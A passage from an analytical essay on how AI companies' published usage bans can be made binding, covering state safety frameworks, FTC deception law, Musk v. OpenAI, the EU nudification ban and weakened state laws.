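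A company could place some of its usage rules under the state laws by writing them into its safety framework. If the framework lists the ban on biological weapons as a safeguard, a company that stopped enforcing the ban might be violating its own framework. This wouldn't work for a rule on election campaigning, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

It would also do little to restrain military work. Both states exclude lawful activity by the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company that signed an all-lawful-purposes clause with the Pentagon might therefore escape a penalty in California for breaking its own published rule.

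### When a broken promise counts as deception

Deception law is broader because it applies to almost any claim a business makes to its customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said in a 1983 policy statement that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

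If a company states on its website that it doesn't supply mass surveillance programmes while supplying one, it is misleading every customer who chose it for that reason, and the FTC could act. The case is weaker if the published policy allows exceptions for approved governments, because a careful reader would know that the ban is incomplete.

Now suppose the company has kept its promise not to serve surveillance customers, but announces that it will accept them from next month. Its old statement was true while it was on the website, and the policy warned that it could change. The FTC would have to show that the company had already decided to drop the ban while still advertising it, or had led people to think the ban was permanent. Deception law therefore works best against companies that were never sincere, and is less suited to time inconsistency, which leads even sincere companies to break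 their promises.

The FTC has had more success when a company applied a new rule to something customers had already handed over. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. In 2003 it changed its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. The FTC charged that this was unfair, and Gateway settled in 2004. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed not to apply such changes to old data without permission. Customers rarely hand over anything comparable under a usage ban. The closest equivalent might be a year's fee that a customer paid in advance because of a ban the company dropped in the second month.

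An FTC settlement can restrain a company far more than the original promise did. The company usually agrees to a 20-year order, and each later violation can cost it more than $50,000. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. If an AI company settled a case about a false usage promise, the order could turn that promise into a legal duty.

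People who relied on a usage policy can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, but other laws may help them. California forbids employers from using knowingly false statements about the kind of work to persuade people to move for a job, and lets people who were misled claim double damages. An engineer who moved could use this law against a company that hid its plans for weapons work, but not against one that decided to do that work two years later.

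After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive left over breaches of its ethics code, shareholders argued that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2017 because the code set out aspirations and didn't guarantee anyone's conduct. A company that writes "we aim to avoid harmful uses" will probably get the same protection, but a court can check a factual statement such as "we have no weapons customers".

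### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now using these powers to investigate AI companies. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and two weeks later it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, and that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too.

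The inquiry is mainly about safety incidents. No report says that the FTC is examining changes to usage policies, though the marketing materials could show what the companies told customers about their limits. The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and it has not announced any finding against either company.

States can use their own deception laws without waiting for the FTC. On the day the agency sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. The suit concerns statements about an existing product, which are easier to challenge than a policy change announced for the future.

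A company can't rely on the FTC to be neutral in enforcing promises that the government dislikes. The president can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will, so the agency is unlikely to punish a company for dropping a ban that the administration wanted it to drop. It might instead investigate a company that kept such a ban. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The inquiry doesn't prove that the government is retaliating, because the safety incidents give the FTC a legitimate reason to investigate.

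The administration has also encouraged new promises. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police their own AI development. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) notes that the rules resembled what the companies were already doing. If a company falsely said it was keeping the pledge, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. But the pledge doesn't stop a company from openly withdrawing.

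### Musk v. OpenAI and the cost of waiting

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the best-known attempt to enforce an AI company's founding promise. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI to benefit humanity, without needing to make money for investors. Musk, who had donated about $38 million, sued in 2024. He argued that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI had turned a charity into a business, and that his donations had created a charitable trust, which legally required the money to be used for its original purpose.

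In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit continued. She thought it debatable whether the emails and other messages he relied on amounted to a contract or a charitable trust. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal.

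The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's founding promise was binding, but it shows how gradual change can defeat a claim. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 and took large investments from Microsoft over several years. The time limit for a claim runs from when a person knew, or should have known, of the breach, so somebody who tolerates the first few changes to a usage policy, hoping the company will stop there, could lose the right to object. A dated register of changes helps by showing when each claim might have begun.

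Musk would have had a stronger case if he had made his donations under a signed agreement that named the permitted uses and said what would happen if OpenAI departed from them. Few people who rely on a usage policy have even as much evidence of a promise as Musk had in his emails. The attorneys general of California and Delaware achieved more than Musk because they reviewed OpenAI's restructuring before it was complete.

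### How a direct ban replaces the promise

A direct ban avoids most of these arguments about what a company promised. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

Company rules had already failed to prevent such images. Around New Year 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children, even though xAI's usage policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people at the time.

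The EU's ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images of identifiable adults who haven't consented. It applies to companies that sell AI systems for making such material, companies that sell systems without reasonable measures to prevent it, and people who use AI systems to make it. The rule about reasonable measures matters because it can cover a general chatbot like Grok, which isn't sold as a nudification app. Penalties for breaking the AI Act's prohibitions can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

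| | Ban in a usage policy | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove it | The company | The EU's lawmakers |
| Who must obey it | That company's users | Every company selling in the EU, and users there |
| If the company doesn't enforce it | Usually no fixed penalty | Up to €35m or 7% of turnover |
| Where it applies | Wherever the company sells | The EU |

OpenAI's policy also prohibits non-consensual intimate images. If OpenAI deleted that rule, it would still have to prevent such images in the EU. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a fine of 7% would be $1.4 billion, far more than it could expect to earn from the images. The EU ban also reduces competitive pressure to allow them, because a rival in the EU can't lawfully take the customers that OpenAI turns away.

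The ban will be hard to enforce against people who download an open model and run it at home, because regulators will find it hard to detect what those people make. Companies and regulators will also disagree about which measures are reasonable, so a court may have to decide how often a filter can fail before its maker is liable.

A ban of this kind is also much harder to get for military and intelligence work. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the EU couldn't prohibit autonomous weapons just by adding them to the Act's list of banned practices. Unlike nudification apps, which had few respectable defenders, mass surveillance has powerful ones, since the government that would have to pass the ban may also be the customer. After the Pentagon dispute and its conflicting court rulings, Congress could set the limits for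 every American supplier, but it would have to overcome opposition from the administration.

### Lawmakers can change their minds too

The EU adopted the nudification ban in the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that also delayed other rules. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The rules for such uses had been due to apply on 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment took effect.

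A company that had paid to prepare for August 2026 gained little from being early, while one that had waited got another 16 months. If businesses expect further delays, they will be slower to prepare for the next deadline. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, with lawmakers in the position of the AI company. But the EU also had a good reason to delay, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The decision was probably partly a correction and partly a response to industry pressure.

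New York weakened its law more directly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version 14 weeks later. Cooley's comparison of the two versions shows how much the amendments weakened the law.

| | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
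| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10m | $1m |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30m | $3m |

The amendments also gave a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules, including further publication requirements. The office could ask companies for a list of every weakened commitment, or a redline, without new legislation. California gave its agency no similar power.

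The federal government could remove both state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, as Alston & Bird note, President Trump signed an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. The order can't repeal those laws itself. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and Cooley advised companies that both states' laws would remain in force until Congress or the courts intervened. In May OpenAI was still writing documents to meet California's requirements.

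Even so, a law is much harder to reverse quietly than a usage policy. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it took eight months of public negotiation to pass, during which critics could read the drafts and lobby their representatives. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in a single day, without giving users a vote.

### Would companies simply promise less?

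Companies may make fewer promises if they can be fined for breaking them. Suppose a ban earns a company $30 million a year in trust, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance that it will have an honest reason to break the ban, which it would do openly. If it has to pay a fine of F each time, it expects to pay F/10 a year, so it will make the promise only if F is below $300 million. In the earlier example, where outsiders had a 50% chance of noticing a reversal, a fine of $130 million was enough to deter the company tempted by the $200 million contract. A fine between $130 million and $300 million would therefore deter that reversal and still leave the promise worth making.

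This range can disappear if the ban earns too little. If it earns only $10 million a year, the company will refuse to promise anything once the fine exceeds $100 million. The company would also lose only $90 million in trust, instead of $270 million, if it were caught breaking the promise. With the same 50% chance that outsiders notice, breaking the promise for the contract would cost it 0.5 × ($90 million + F) on average. F would have to be $310 million for that cost to reach $200 million, so no single fine can both deter the company and leave it willing to promise. An escape clause for real emergencies would help, because the company would no longer expect a fine for breaking the promise in one.

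There is already some evidence of companies promising less. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but after SB 53 and the EU Code required a yearly review, it cut these discussions to once a year to match.

Companies can also put their legal duties in a separate document. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its existing Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices align with laws in California and the EU. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework too. The separation may be intended only to help regulators, who want to see each requirement answered in order. But it also lets a company keep ambitious promises in a voluntary document and argue that only the more modest commitments in the compliance document are enforceable. California might reject that argument, because SB 53 defines a framework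 by its content, so any documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk could count.

Liability has not stopped companies from publishing frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, when the EU's rules were taking effect and California was writing its own. The count does not show whether the commitments became weaker. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company must address each topic on the state's list, but can do so with a very modest commitment.

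Losing some promises would do little harm. If a company withdraws a ban as soon as it might have to pay for breaking it, people learn that they shouldn't have relied on the ban, and it is better for them to learn this before they take a job or build a product. The greater harm comes when a company would probably have kept a promise but doesn't make it because its lawyers advise against it.

To keep large developers from staying silent about their policies, lawmakers could list perhaps ten sensitive uses, such as autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and voter profiling. Each developer would have to state whether it permits each use, who can get an exception, and how much notice it will give before changing its answer. A company could still answer that it sells to surveillance programmes and may change its terms at any time. But customers and recruits could at least compare that answer with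 a rival's, and a false answer would be deceptive from the day the company gave it.
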